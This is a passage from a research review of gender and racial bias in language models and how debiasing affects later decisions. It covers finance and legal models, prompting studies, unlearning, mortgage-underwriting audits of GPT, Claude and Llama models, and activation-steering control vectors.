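| Rating how similar two sentences are | −1.01 | −1.95 | −1.34 | −1.10 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | −0.21 | −0.69 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Film review sentiment | −0.11 | −0.81 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

The result for examples with female words was worse than the overall result for every method on every task, 27 comparisons in all. In some cases, the overall score rose while the score for these examples fell. With context debiasing, overall accuracy on film reviews rose by 0.22 points, but accuracy on reviews with female words fell by 0.15. Most of the differences are small, and the film review test has only 187 examples with female words, so a fall of 0.81 points amounts to one or two reviews. The consistency of the pattern is therefore more convincing than any single figure.

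Kaneko and colleagues report that 73% of the duplicate-question examples and 90% of those in another task contain male words, which seems far too many. A search that matched "he" inside "the" would produce such figures, and would also find "her" inside "there". If that happened, fewer examples mention women than the paper reports, and the examples wrongly counted as mentioning women dilute the measured effect on those that do.

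In most tasks, CDA reduced accuracy more on texts with female words than on texts with male words, so a method meant to treat women more equally can give them a larger share of the errors. Hossain and colleagues may have missed this effect in their check for damage, because they used the same film review task and reported only overall accuracy. The problem could be worse in finance, where women are often a small minority, as they were among the speakers in the earnings calls that Sawhney and colleagues studied.

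### Legal models and the gap in finance

Legal text, like financial text, is formal, specialised and full of names and nationalities. Work on debiasing it began with simple word embeddings, in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*. Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç (2024) moved on to BERT-based legal models in *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*. They measured gender bias with templates containing crime words from an FBI database, and developed a debiasing method that fine-tunes the models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They then used LexGLUE, a legal counterpart of GLUE, to check that the models still understood legal language. The templates can show whether a model links crimes with men or women, but not whether it predicts case outcomes equally well for both. An overall LexGLUE score can also hide damage in the way that Kaneko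 and colleagues describe.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, did measure predictions. They fine-tuned LegalBERT, a BERT model pre-trained on legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant claimed a state had violated. They trained one version with an extra penalty, based on the theory that stereotypes follow two dimensions, warmth and competence. The penalty pushes apart the representations of words that are opposites on these dimensions. The table gives averages over five training runs and the seven articles with enough cases. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

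| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, demographic parity difference | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gender, equalized odds gap | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Ethnicity, demographic parity difference | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Ethnicity, equalized odds gap | 0.185 | 0.203 |

The penalty did not consistently reduce either kind of gap and left accuracy about the same, but it made explanations of the model's predictions less reliable. When El Kacemi and colleagues kept only the 5% of the text that an explanation method rated most important, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.170 with the penalty and 0.128 without it.

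This result provides little evidence about CDA or projection, because the penalty separates words such as "friendly" and "hostile" without breaking the link between such words and a social group. El Kacemi and colleagues also tried gendered word pairs, again without success, and describe this as a test of conventional debiasing. But their formula pushes "man" and "woman" apart, whereas projection removes the difference between them.

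The way the study groups judgments is another weakness. For gender, it compares 931 judgments that contain a gender keyword with 69 that do not, rather than comparing male and female applicants. The ethnicity groups, of 136 and 864 judgments, are more useful. They leave out nationality adjectives because the name of the accused state appears in nearly every judgment, a difficulty CDA also faces in financial text.

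*FairLex* reaches a similar conclusion with other methods. It tests several fine-tuning techniques designed to protect the worst-served groups, using legal datasets from four jurisdictions. None of the techniques guaranteed fairness or consistently reduced the differences between groups.

No published study appears to have debiased the finance models FinBERT, FinMA or FinGPT and measured their social bias before and after. Hadj Kacem and colleagues looked for biased labels in all three but did not try to remove the bias. Claims that CDA or projection would work on finance models therefore rest on results from general-purpose models.

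Araci's FinBERT could be tested directly, because it is small and its continued pre-training used Reuters text. A developer could repeat that stage twice, once with the original text alone and once with gender-swapped copies added (counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA), then fine-tune both versions on the same sentiment labels. The test would need many counterfactual pairs, because FinBERT's flip rate for gender is only 0.69%. If CDA halved that rate, the number of flips in 1,000 pairs would fall from about seven to three or four, which could easily be chance. In 10,000 pairs it would fall from 69 to about 35, which is much less likely to be chance.

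## Whether debiasing a pre-trained model makes its later decisions fairer

Researchers have mostly judged debiasing methods by the associations left in the model before anyone gives it a task. A bank cares about how the model behaves after it has been adapted to assess loan applications. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that stereotypes a model absorbs in pre-training carry over into the task it later performs and cause harm there.

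If the hypothesis is right, a developer such as Meta could debias a model once, and every bank or research team that adapted it would get fairer results without having to collect data on anyone's sex or race. If it is wrong, a bank gains little by choosing a model for its low stereotype score and needs to look for bias in its own training data and decisions.

### Early tests with fine-tuning

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found that the effects of debiasing can carry over when a model is fine-tuned again. They trained RoBERTa, a general-purpose variant of BERT, to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the model, without the penalty, on a different collection of hate speech. The two collections came from the social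 network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

The table shows how unevenly the final models flagged harmless sentences that mention different groups. For each group term, Jin and colleagues took the absolute difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the differences. A lower total means the models treated the groups more evenly.

| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
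|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other collection first, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other collection first, with penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra hate speech training. The penalty contributed less than two points in each case, which is within the variation between runs. But it helped more when both stages used posts from Gab, lowering the total from 17.7 to 10.0. Debiasing during the final task worked best in all three cases.

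Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, were more sceptical. They made word embeddings more or less biased, used them to build systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the systems' performance gaps. The two measures rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, but in most they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions. The study used older word embeddings, so the result does not apply directly to language models.

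Steed and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed. Applying SentenceDebias before fine-tuning weakened the model's associations between pronouns and occupations but hardly changed the classifier. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". A version trained from random weights had almost the same pattern of gender gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. That version had no pre-training to inherit stereotypes from, so most of the pattern must have come from the biographies.

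Intrinsic and extrinsic bias still had a correlation of 0.43 in the ordinary RoBERTa. The two can be correlated without one causing the other if the pre-training text and the biographies both describe more male than female surgeons. In a regression by Steed and colleagues, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of the "she" to the "he" true positive rate. Reducing intrinsic bias by as much as SentenceDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

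Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies did not close the gaps either. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) found the same with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, but tested biographies and online comments rather than loans. The gaps shrank for every occupation when they deleted 75 common words that BERT represents as close to "he" or "she". A bank that only removes or balances explicit mentions of sex could therefore miss much of the problem.

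### Mismatched measures and flawed test sentences

A weak correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias may mean that bias does not transfer, or that the two tests measure different things. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, found evidence for the second explanation. They compared 19 general-purpose models and found few significant positive correlations. One intrinsic test measured how closely a model associates groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, while one extrinsic test measured how toxic its writing about those groups was. When they put toxic and non-toxic words into the intrinsic test, its correlation with the extrinsic test rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. For race it stayed at 0.41, and many other correlations remained insignificant, so mismatched measures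 explain only part of the weak correlation.

The choice of data can affect the correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic bias tests as much as the choice of measure. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeats an experiment that had found strong correlations when both tests used the same dataset. With a different dataset for the intrinsic test, the correlation disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalyses the work of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with word lists drawn from the task data. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech.

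Faulty test sentences weaken correlations further. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two pronoun tests, WinoBias and Winogender. According to *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, such benchmarks often fail to state clearly what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions. If a pair of sentences differs in more than the stereotype, a model's preference between them is partly noise. A standard formula shows the effect:

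$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, the share of variation in each test's scores that reflects real differences between models. If the true correlation is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.32. With 19 models, a correlation below about 0.46 is not statistically significant, so researchers could easily miss a strong relationship.

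Unreliable tests also make it harder to choose a model. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that many intrinsic measures of bias are incompatible with one another and do not correlate with unfair allocation in later tasks. A bank could therefore rank the same models differently depending on which test it used.

### The same measure before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) avoided the mismatch by using the same measure at both stages. They also studied prompting instead of fine-tuning, so the models' weights stayed unchanged. They tested Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, all of which are general-purpose models.

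The test used 3,160 WinoBias sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. For the intrinsic measurement, Sivakumar and colleagues checked which occupation the model considered the more likely continuation. For the extrinsic one, they asked it in a multiple-choice question whom the pronoun referred to. The selection bias for occupation $o$ is

$$b_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{"he"}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{"she"})$$

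and a model's overall score is the average size of $b_o$ across 40 occupations, ignoring the sign. The correlation between the two sets of $b_o$ was at least 0.94 for every model. In a separate question-answering test, correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but could be as low as 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means that the pattern across occupations persists, not that the amount of bias stays the same. Suppose prompting multiplies every occupation's bias by 0.45:

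| Occupation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +40 | +18 |
| Analyst | +20 | +9 |
| Cashier | −20 | −9 |
| Nurse | −40 | −18 |
| Average size | 30 | 13.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, although the bias has fallen by more than half. Similarly, when Sivakumar and colleagues prompted Llama 3 70B, its score fell from 21.96 to 9.88 percentage points, while the correlation was 0.94. The decrease was smaller for Llama 3 8B, from 36.87 to 27.79, and for Falcon, from 29.46 to 28.23. For prompts without solved examples, the published results for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column, probably because of a copying error.

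The average improvement from prompting came from sentences in which the context makes clear whom the pronoun refers to. In the other half, where the context leaves this ambiguous, prompting increased the bias of Llama 3 8B from 46.0 to 48.7 points and that of Falcon from 39.7 to 45.4.

The 0.94 figure is good evidence that prompting preserves a model's gender associations, at least for this kind of question. It is weaker evidence that a stereotype test can predict credit decisions, because both stages used the same sentences and nearly the same question. Sivakumar and colleagues measured only correlation and do not claim causation.

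### Prompts intended to reduce bias

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several debiasing prompts. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy covers only the sentences that have a correct answer.

| Prompt | Bias score | Correlation with intrinsic bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Model explains possible stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 | 94.0% |
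| Model reconsiders its answer | 29.6 | 0.97 | 93.6% |
| Neutral placeholders first, then original terms | 5.7 | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| Statement that all members of a stereotyped job are of the other sex | 18.1 | −0.62 | 87.9% |
| Same statement with "most" | 9.3 | −0.47 | 96.0% |

Asking the model to reflect on stereotypes slightly increased its bias. Neutral placeholders worked best, but on the other three models the correlation with intrinsic bias stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The last two prompts partly reversed the stereotypes, which explains the negative correlations. A strongly negative correlation is no fairer than a strongly positive one, because it means the model now favours the opposite answers. None of the methods worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

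Solved examples in the prompt had a similar effect to the best instructions. With 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, chosen mostly from the occupations with the most bias, Llama 3 8B's score fell to 15.1, but the correlation remained at least 0.90.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal its remaining bias. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five general-purpose models and found that the correlation between bias in their reasoning and bias in their answers was below 0.6 in most cases.

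### Associations that did not affect decisions

Newer models' associations do not necessarily affect their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Eight general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status based on a surname. They then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with both an elite and a common surname, with the same qualifications.

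Gemini gave elite surnames 62.1 more points than common surnames for high-status institutions, but its scores for candidates with the two types of surname differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the effect on scores was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less precise, but none showed a large advantage for elite surnames. Across models, the correlation between the surname association and the decisions was 0.20. With only eight models, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship.

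The results are compatible with those of Sivakumar and colleagues because the tasks differ. In a WinoBias question, the model has to link a pronoun with an occupation, so a stereotype can supply the answer. In Abdullah X's main test, the model had four pieces of relevant evidence and instructions on how to weight them. A loan application with complete financial information is closer to Abdullah X's test, but stereotypes can have more influence when the application contains little information.

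### Balancing "women" and "men"

Measuring correlations cannot show whether debiasing a model improves its later decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) debiased three general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini, then adapted them to prediction tasks. They call their method fairness-aware concept unlearning (FACU).

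The training questions are about money and work. One asks "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and offers the answers "women" and "men". Let $p_s$ be the probability of the stereotypical answer, here "women", and $p_a$ the probability of the other one. The method uses four loss terms:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_s] \qquad L_{\text{learn}} = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_a]$$

$$L_{\text{gap}} = \mathbb{E}[(p_s - p_a)^2] \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{neutral } x}\left[\text{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

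Training minimises a weighted sum of the four, with the unlearning term subtracted:

$$w_1 L_{\text{learn}} + w_2 L_{\text{gap}} + w_3 L_{\text{norm}} - w_4 L_{\text{unlearn}}$$

Subtracting the unlearning term lowers the probability of "women", and the learning term raises that of "men". The gap term penalises any difference between the two. The remaining term, $L_{\text{norm}}$, is meant to keep the new model $\theta$ close to the original $\theta_0$ on unrelated questions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

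Without the gap term, the unlearning and learning terms can make the model favour the opposite stereotype. The table shows the average probability of the stereotypical answer on questions not used in training.

| Model | Original | Unlearning without the gap term | FACU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 69.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.7% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 70.9% | 0.8% | 48.6% |

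FACU brought all three models close to 50% with almost no change in how well they predict ordinary text. But the formula does not guarantee an even balance, because when $p_s = p_a$ the gap term stops pushing in either direction, while the unlearning and learning terms still push towards "men". The outcome therefore also depends on the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ and the learning rate, which Arzaghi and colleagues chose to give the smallest gap on a separate set of questions.

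Opposite biases on different questions could also cancel out in these averages, as they could in the measure Hossain and colleagues used. The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. On CrowS-Pairs, the gap between the two answers fell from 0.616 to 0.427 for Llama, but only from 0.631 to 0.600 for Phi.

### Effects on credit, employment and income predictions

Arzaghi and colleagues used each model in two ways. In the first, they kept the model's weights fixed and used it as a feature extractor. It turned a written description of a person into numbers, and a logistic regression learned to make predictions from them. In the second, they fine-tuned the model itself with low-rank adaptation.

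Arzaghi and colleagues used three tasks: classifying borrowers as good or bad risks (German Credit), predicting who was employed from a 2018 survey in Utah (ACS Employment), and predicting who earned more than $50,000 from US census data (Adult). They measured the differences between men and women in accuracy, rates of positive predictions (demographic parity) and error rates (equalized odds). FACU reduced these differences in 24 of 27 comparisons with feature extraction and in 23 of 27 with fine-tuning.

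The reductions were mostly small. The next table shows the equalized odds gap, averaged over the three models. Arzaghi and colleagues define this gap as the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates. For the CDA columns, they also applied CDA to the task's training examples.

| Setting and dataset | Original | FACU | CDA | FACU and CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature extraction* | | | | |
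| ACS Employment | 0.273 | 0.256 | 0.267 | 0.179 |
| Adult | 0.298 | 0.289 | 0.299 | 0.291 |
| German Credit | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.098 |
| *Fine-tuning* | | | | |
| ACS Employment | 0.284 | 0.266 | 0.276 | 0.260 |
| Adult | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.306 | 0.287 |
| German Credit | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.148 | 0.152 |

FACU cut the gap between "women" and "men" in a stereotype test on the training topic by 85% to 93%, but it never cut the average equalized odds gap in the model's later decisions by more than 10%.

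Changes in demographic parity are harder to interpret. In the employment data, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, so a perfectly accurate model would have a difference of 0.10. With feature extraction, the original models already averaged a smaller difference of 0.077, and FACU lowered it to 0.063. The predicted employment rates for men and women were therefore closer together than the real rates. Whether that is fairer depends on whether fairness is defined as demographic parity or equalized odds. The fall in the equalized odds gap is an improvement because it means the model's error rates became more similar for men and women.

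Six of the seven comparisons in which FACU failed were on German Credit, the only dataset about lending. Fine-tuning Llama after FACU raised its equalized odds gap there from 0.130 to 0.240, whereas Phi's gap fell from 0.214 to 0.109. With feature extraction, all three of Gemma's measures became worse. Such swings are likely in a dataset this small. With or without FACU, the fine-tuned models were right only 64% to 68% of the time, less often than the 70% achieved by calling every borrower a good risk, so these results are weak evidence about any credit model a bank would be willing to use.

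The statistical results also warrant caution. Arzaghi and colleagues report significant improvements in demographic parity and equalized odds ($p = 0.019$ for each). In one passage they also describe the change in the accuracy gap as significant, but its $p$-value is 0.089. These $p$-values match a one-sided test that counts how many of the nine fine-tuning comparisons improved, regardless of the amount. The comparisons are not independent, since three models share each dataset. Arzaghi and colleagues also used the test data, rather than separate data, to choose the most accurate version of each model.

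### Combining FACU with other methods

The largest gain in fairness came from using FACU and CDA together on the employment data with feature extraction. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.273 to 0.179, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.8%. Neither method alone reduced the gap nearly as much. On German Credit, however, CDA alone had a smaller average gap than the combination in both settings. With feature extraction, CDA alone and the combination also lowered accuracy on German Credit from about 80% to just over 70%.

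Arzaghi and colleagues report $p$-values of 0.004 or less for the combination, compared with 0.008 to 0.363 for CDA alone. This comparison appears uneven, because the figures for the combination match a count over all 18 comparisons, while those for CDA alone match a count over only the nine fine-tuned ones. Counting all 18 for CDA alone gives $p$-values of 0.002 to 0.006. The tests therefore do not show that the combination is more reliable than CDA alone, although the combination's effect was much larger in one case.

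Adding a prompt that asks the fine-tuned model to reconsider its answer was less dependable. Together with FACU, it reduced Llama's equalized odds gap on Adult from 0.300 to 0.229. But it increased Phi's gap on the employment data from 0.318 to 0.443 and lowered Gemma's accuracy on German Credit to 47.5%.

### How the type of adaptation matters

The evidence suggests that debiasing a model before fine-tuning makes its later decisions slightly fairer at most. Steed and colleagues found almost no benefit from debiasing RoBERTa first, while Arzaghi and colleagues found small benefits in most cases. One possible reason for the difference is that Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies, whereas Arzaghi and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights in place. But the studies also used different models, tasks and debiasing methods,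 and neither tested the effect of each difference separately.

The case for debiasing is slightly stronger with feature extraction, because the debiased weights do not change, but this alone does not guarantee fairer decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept their embeddings fixed and found no reliable link between bias in the embeddings and bias in later decisions. When Jin and colleagues froze the debiased weights before the final task, bias fell on Gab but rose on Stormfront, and the models became less accurate on both. A logistic regression trained on debiased features can still learn unequal treatment from its labels.

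Prompting gives the clearest evidence that a model's associations persist, but none of these studies debiased a model's weights and then prompted it to make decisions about people. Abdullah X's results suggest that debiasing could help little when the prompt supplies good evidence and clear criteria, because the original associations had little effect in that case.

All of these experiments used general-purpose models or word embeddings, not models trained for finance. Araci's FinBERT and FinMA add a stage of financial training between the base model and a bank's own task. Debiasing BERT or LLaMA would help a bank that uses FinBERT or FinMA only if the effect survived that stage as well, and nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

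## Instructions and internal interventions in mortgage decisions

A lender can try to make a ready-made language model fairer without retraining it, either by adding an instruction to be unbiased or, if the model's weights are public, by changing its activations while it processes an application. Three audits relevant to these options gave general-purpose models mortgage applications that differed only in a cue to the applicant's race. Their conclusions differ on whether an instruction reduces bias or only hides it, and on whether equal decisions are enough. None of the audits tested a model fine-tuned on credit data, such as CALM.

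### Real applications with the race changed

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, estimated that Black applicants would need credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024. The headline figure in Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, is 52 points, but this is an average across several models, and the estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is still about 120.

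The audit used 1,000 real applications that US lenders received in 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so Bowen and colleagues tested each application with scores of 640, 715 and 790. They also varied whether the applicant was labelled Black or white, which gave six versions of each application. GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to approve each version and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in steps of half a percentage point.

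They then estimated the effect of the label with a regression:

$$y_{im} = \beta_S S_{im} + \beta_B B_{im} + \phi_i + u_{im}$$

Here $y_{im}$ is the model's answer for version $m$ of application $i$, $S$ is the credit score in standard deviations (one is 61 points), $B$ is 1 if the label is "Black", and $u$ is the remaining error. The term $\phi_i$ is a separate constant for each application, so the regression compares only versions of the same application.

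GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of mortgage applications when the applicant was labelled white and 87% of the same applications when the applicant was labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. One standard deviation of credit score (61 points) changed the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the race label had the same effect as $(8.5 / 4.3) \times 61 \approx 120$ points of credit score.

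This conversion is rough because the credit score mattered much more for Black applicants. When Bowen and colleagues let its effect differ by race, a one-standard-deviation increase added 1.9 percentage points for white applicants and 6.7 for Black applicants. At those rates, a Black applicant would need a score about 77 points higher to match a white applicant with an average score. A white applicant's score would have to fall by about 273 points to match a Black applicant with an average score, which is well outside the 150-point range they tested. The gap of 8.5 percentage points is a more reliable measure than any of these credit-score equivalents.

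Black applicants also got interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher on average. Both gaps were larger for riskier borrowers. For an applicant with a score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap 47 basis points. On a typical loan of $334,000, that rate gap adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

In further tests, Hispanic applicants fared slightly worse than applicants with no stated race, and 70-year-olds slightly worse than 30-year-olds. There was no significant difference between men and women.

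### Gaps across model generations

Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with seven other models. A negative approval gap in the table means the model approved fewer Black applicants, and a positive rate gap means it charged them more.

| Model | Approved overall | Approval gap (percentage points) | Rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 58% | −31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | 86% | −8.3 | 37 |
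| GPT-4, 2023 | 87% | 0.3 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | 91% | −8.5 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | −1.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | −9.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 0.0 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | −0.3 | 24 |

Newer models were not consistently fairer. The approval gap fell sharply between the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4 had no significant gap while its successor had a gap of 8.5 points. Larger models were not consistently fairer either, since Opus had a much bigger approval gap than the smaller Sonnet.

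All eight models gave Black applicants higher interest rates, including the three without a significant approval gap. Llama 3 70B approved nearly everyone but gave Black applicants rates 24 basis points higher, so an audit that checks only approvals can miss unequal treatment.

The 9.8-point gap for Opus understates the difference in treatment because it covers only the prompts Opus answered. Opus answered almost every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. When it refused, it often objected to the inclusion of race in a lending decision. If refusals count as non-approvals, the approval rates are about 84% for white applicants and 55% for Black applicants, a gap of 29 points.

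Bowen and colleagues ran the main test on GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and again in July. Between the two runs, the approval gap rose from 8.5 to 13.5 percentage points and the interest rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. The standard error of each approval gap was about half a percentage point, too small for chance in the choice of applications to explain the increase.

All these models are now old. *MortarBench* (2026) covers newer ones and suggests that names still affect some mortgage tasks. It adds incoming transfers to applicants' bank statements and asks the model which came from abroad. Seven models classified 15.7% of transfers from payers with English names as foreign, compared with more than half for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names, even when those names were written in Latin letters. A wrong answer could lead a lender to question an applicant's funds, although the test concerns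 language rather than race, and identifying a transfer is not a lending decision.

### Telling the model to be unbiased

Bowen and colleagues then added one sentence before each question to GPT-4 Turbo: "You should use no bias in making this decision". In a separate test, they instead told it to comply with fair-lending law. The table shows the remaining gaps and how each group's results changed from the original prompt.

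| | No instruction | "Use no bias" | Comply with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap (percentage points) | −8.5 | 0.1 | −2.4 |
| Rate gap (basis points) | 35 | 14 | 25 |
| Change in approvals, white | – | +0.2 | −4.2 |
| Change in approvals, Black | – | +8.8 | +1.9 |
| Change in rates, white | – | −11 | +18 |
| Change in rates, Black | – | −32 | +8 |

The first instruction eliminated the approval gap and cut the rate gap by 61%. The model treated Black applicants better, and white applicants were no worse off. The legal instruction narrowed both gaps by less and made the model stricter overall. A lender that looked only at the gaps would count this as an improvement, even though Black applicants paid about 8 basis points more than with no instruction.

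The success of the first instruction is surprising because Sivakumar and colleagues found that telling Llama 3 8B to avoid bias barely changed how it matched pronouns with occupations. The results may differ because a race label in a loan application is easy to identify and ignore, whereas a question about an ambiguous pronoun gives the model little other information to use. The choice of model could also matter, since Bowen and colleagues tested their instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo.

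They also did not try a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "You should take care in making this decision", so some of the effect could come from adding any sentence to the prompt.

### Leaving race out

Lenders in the United States may not use race in mortgage decisions, so a real prompt would not normally state it. Bowen and colleagues tested this case with 1,000 approved loans for which they had the borrowers' actual credit scores. When the prompt did not mention race, GPT-4 Turbo gave Black borrowers rates that were 30 basis points higher on average. Adjusting for credit score, debt relative to income and loan size relative to property value reduced the difference to 5.5 basis points, which was no longer significant. When the prompt stated the borrower's real race, the adjusted gap was 43 basis points.

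Bowen and colleagues found no significant racial difference in missed payments on these loans, which suggests that the higher rates did not reflect higher risk. However, the estimate is imprecise. After adjustment, Black borrowers were 2.5 percentage points less likely than other borrowers to miss a payment, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

A mortgage application that omits the applicant's race can still contain cues to it. When Bowen and colleagues used names that most people perceive as Black or white, the Black-sounding names lowered approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised interest rates by 10 basis points. Placing the applicant in the city with the state's highest share of Black residents, rather than the lowest, raised interest rates by 6 basis points but did not significantly change approvals. Names and cities may also suggest income or education, so these effects may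 not be responses to race alone.

These gaps are much smaller than those for an explicit label, but they are closer to what a lender would face in practice. Bowen and colleagues did not test the "no bias" instruction with names or cities, so their evidence that an instruction works comes from the less realistic case of explicit labels.

### Control vectors

Cook and Kazinnik (2025) argue in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that instructions may mask bias without correcting it, and they propose changing the model's activations instead. They tested five open models from 2024: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Command R and Command R+.

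The simplest prompt gave only a man's race and credit score. At scores below about 600, Mistral quoted Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants with the same scores, but it was more confident in approving the Black applicants' loans. Which group the model appeared to favour would therefore have depended on whether an audit measured rates or approvals.

A more detailed prompt added income, loan amount, debt relative to income and loan size relative to the property's value. Cook and Kazinnik used 197 simulated applicants whose characteristics resembled those of real ones. With this prompt, all five models quoted Black applicants higher rates on average, by 5 to 32 basis points. Command R's quotes for them went from 97 basis points lower with the simple prompt to 23 higher with the detailed one.

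To build a control vector, Cook and Kazinnik wrote pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence with "white". They ran both through the model and recorded the activations at each layer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations and computes new ones. For a pair $(x_i, y_i)$, the difference at layer $k$ is

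$$d_{i,k} = h_k(x_i) - h_k(y_i)$$

where $h_k$ is the layer's activations. Principal component analysis then finds the main direction that these differences share. When the model processes a loan application, a multiple of that direction's part for each layer, $v_k$, is added to the activations:

$$h_k' = h_k + \alpha v_k$$

This is a form of activation steering. It leaves the weights unchanged and, unlike projection, adds the same amount of the direction, set by $\alpha$, to the activations for every text.

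Cook and Kazinnik applied the vector to only one group's applications and compared the new rates with the other group's original rates. They tried values of $\alpha$ between −0.2 and 0.2 and kept the one with the smallest average gap, ignoring the gap's direction. The table shows the results for the detailed prompt with race stated.

| Model | Gap before (basis points) | Gap after | Reduction | Group whose applications they steered |
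|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 | 72% | Black |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 | 71% | White |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 | 46% | White |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 | 32% | White |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6% | White |

Cook and Kazinnik report reductions of about 33% on average and up to roughly 70%. The average includes the simple prompt and tests that replaced the race label with a university, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University. These universities are a poor substitute for race because they also differ in religion, as Brigham Young is closely tied to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

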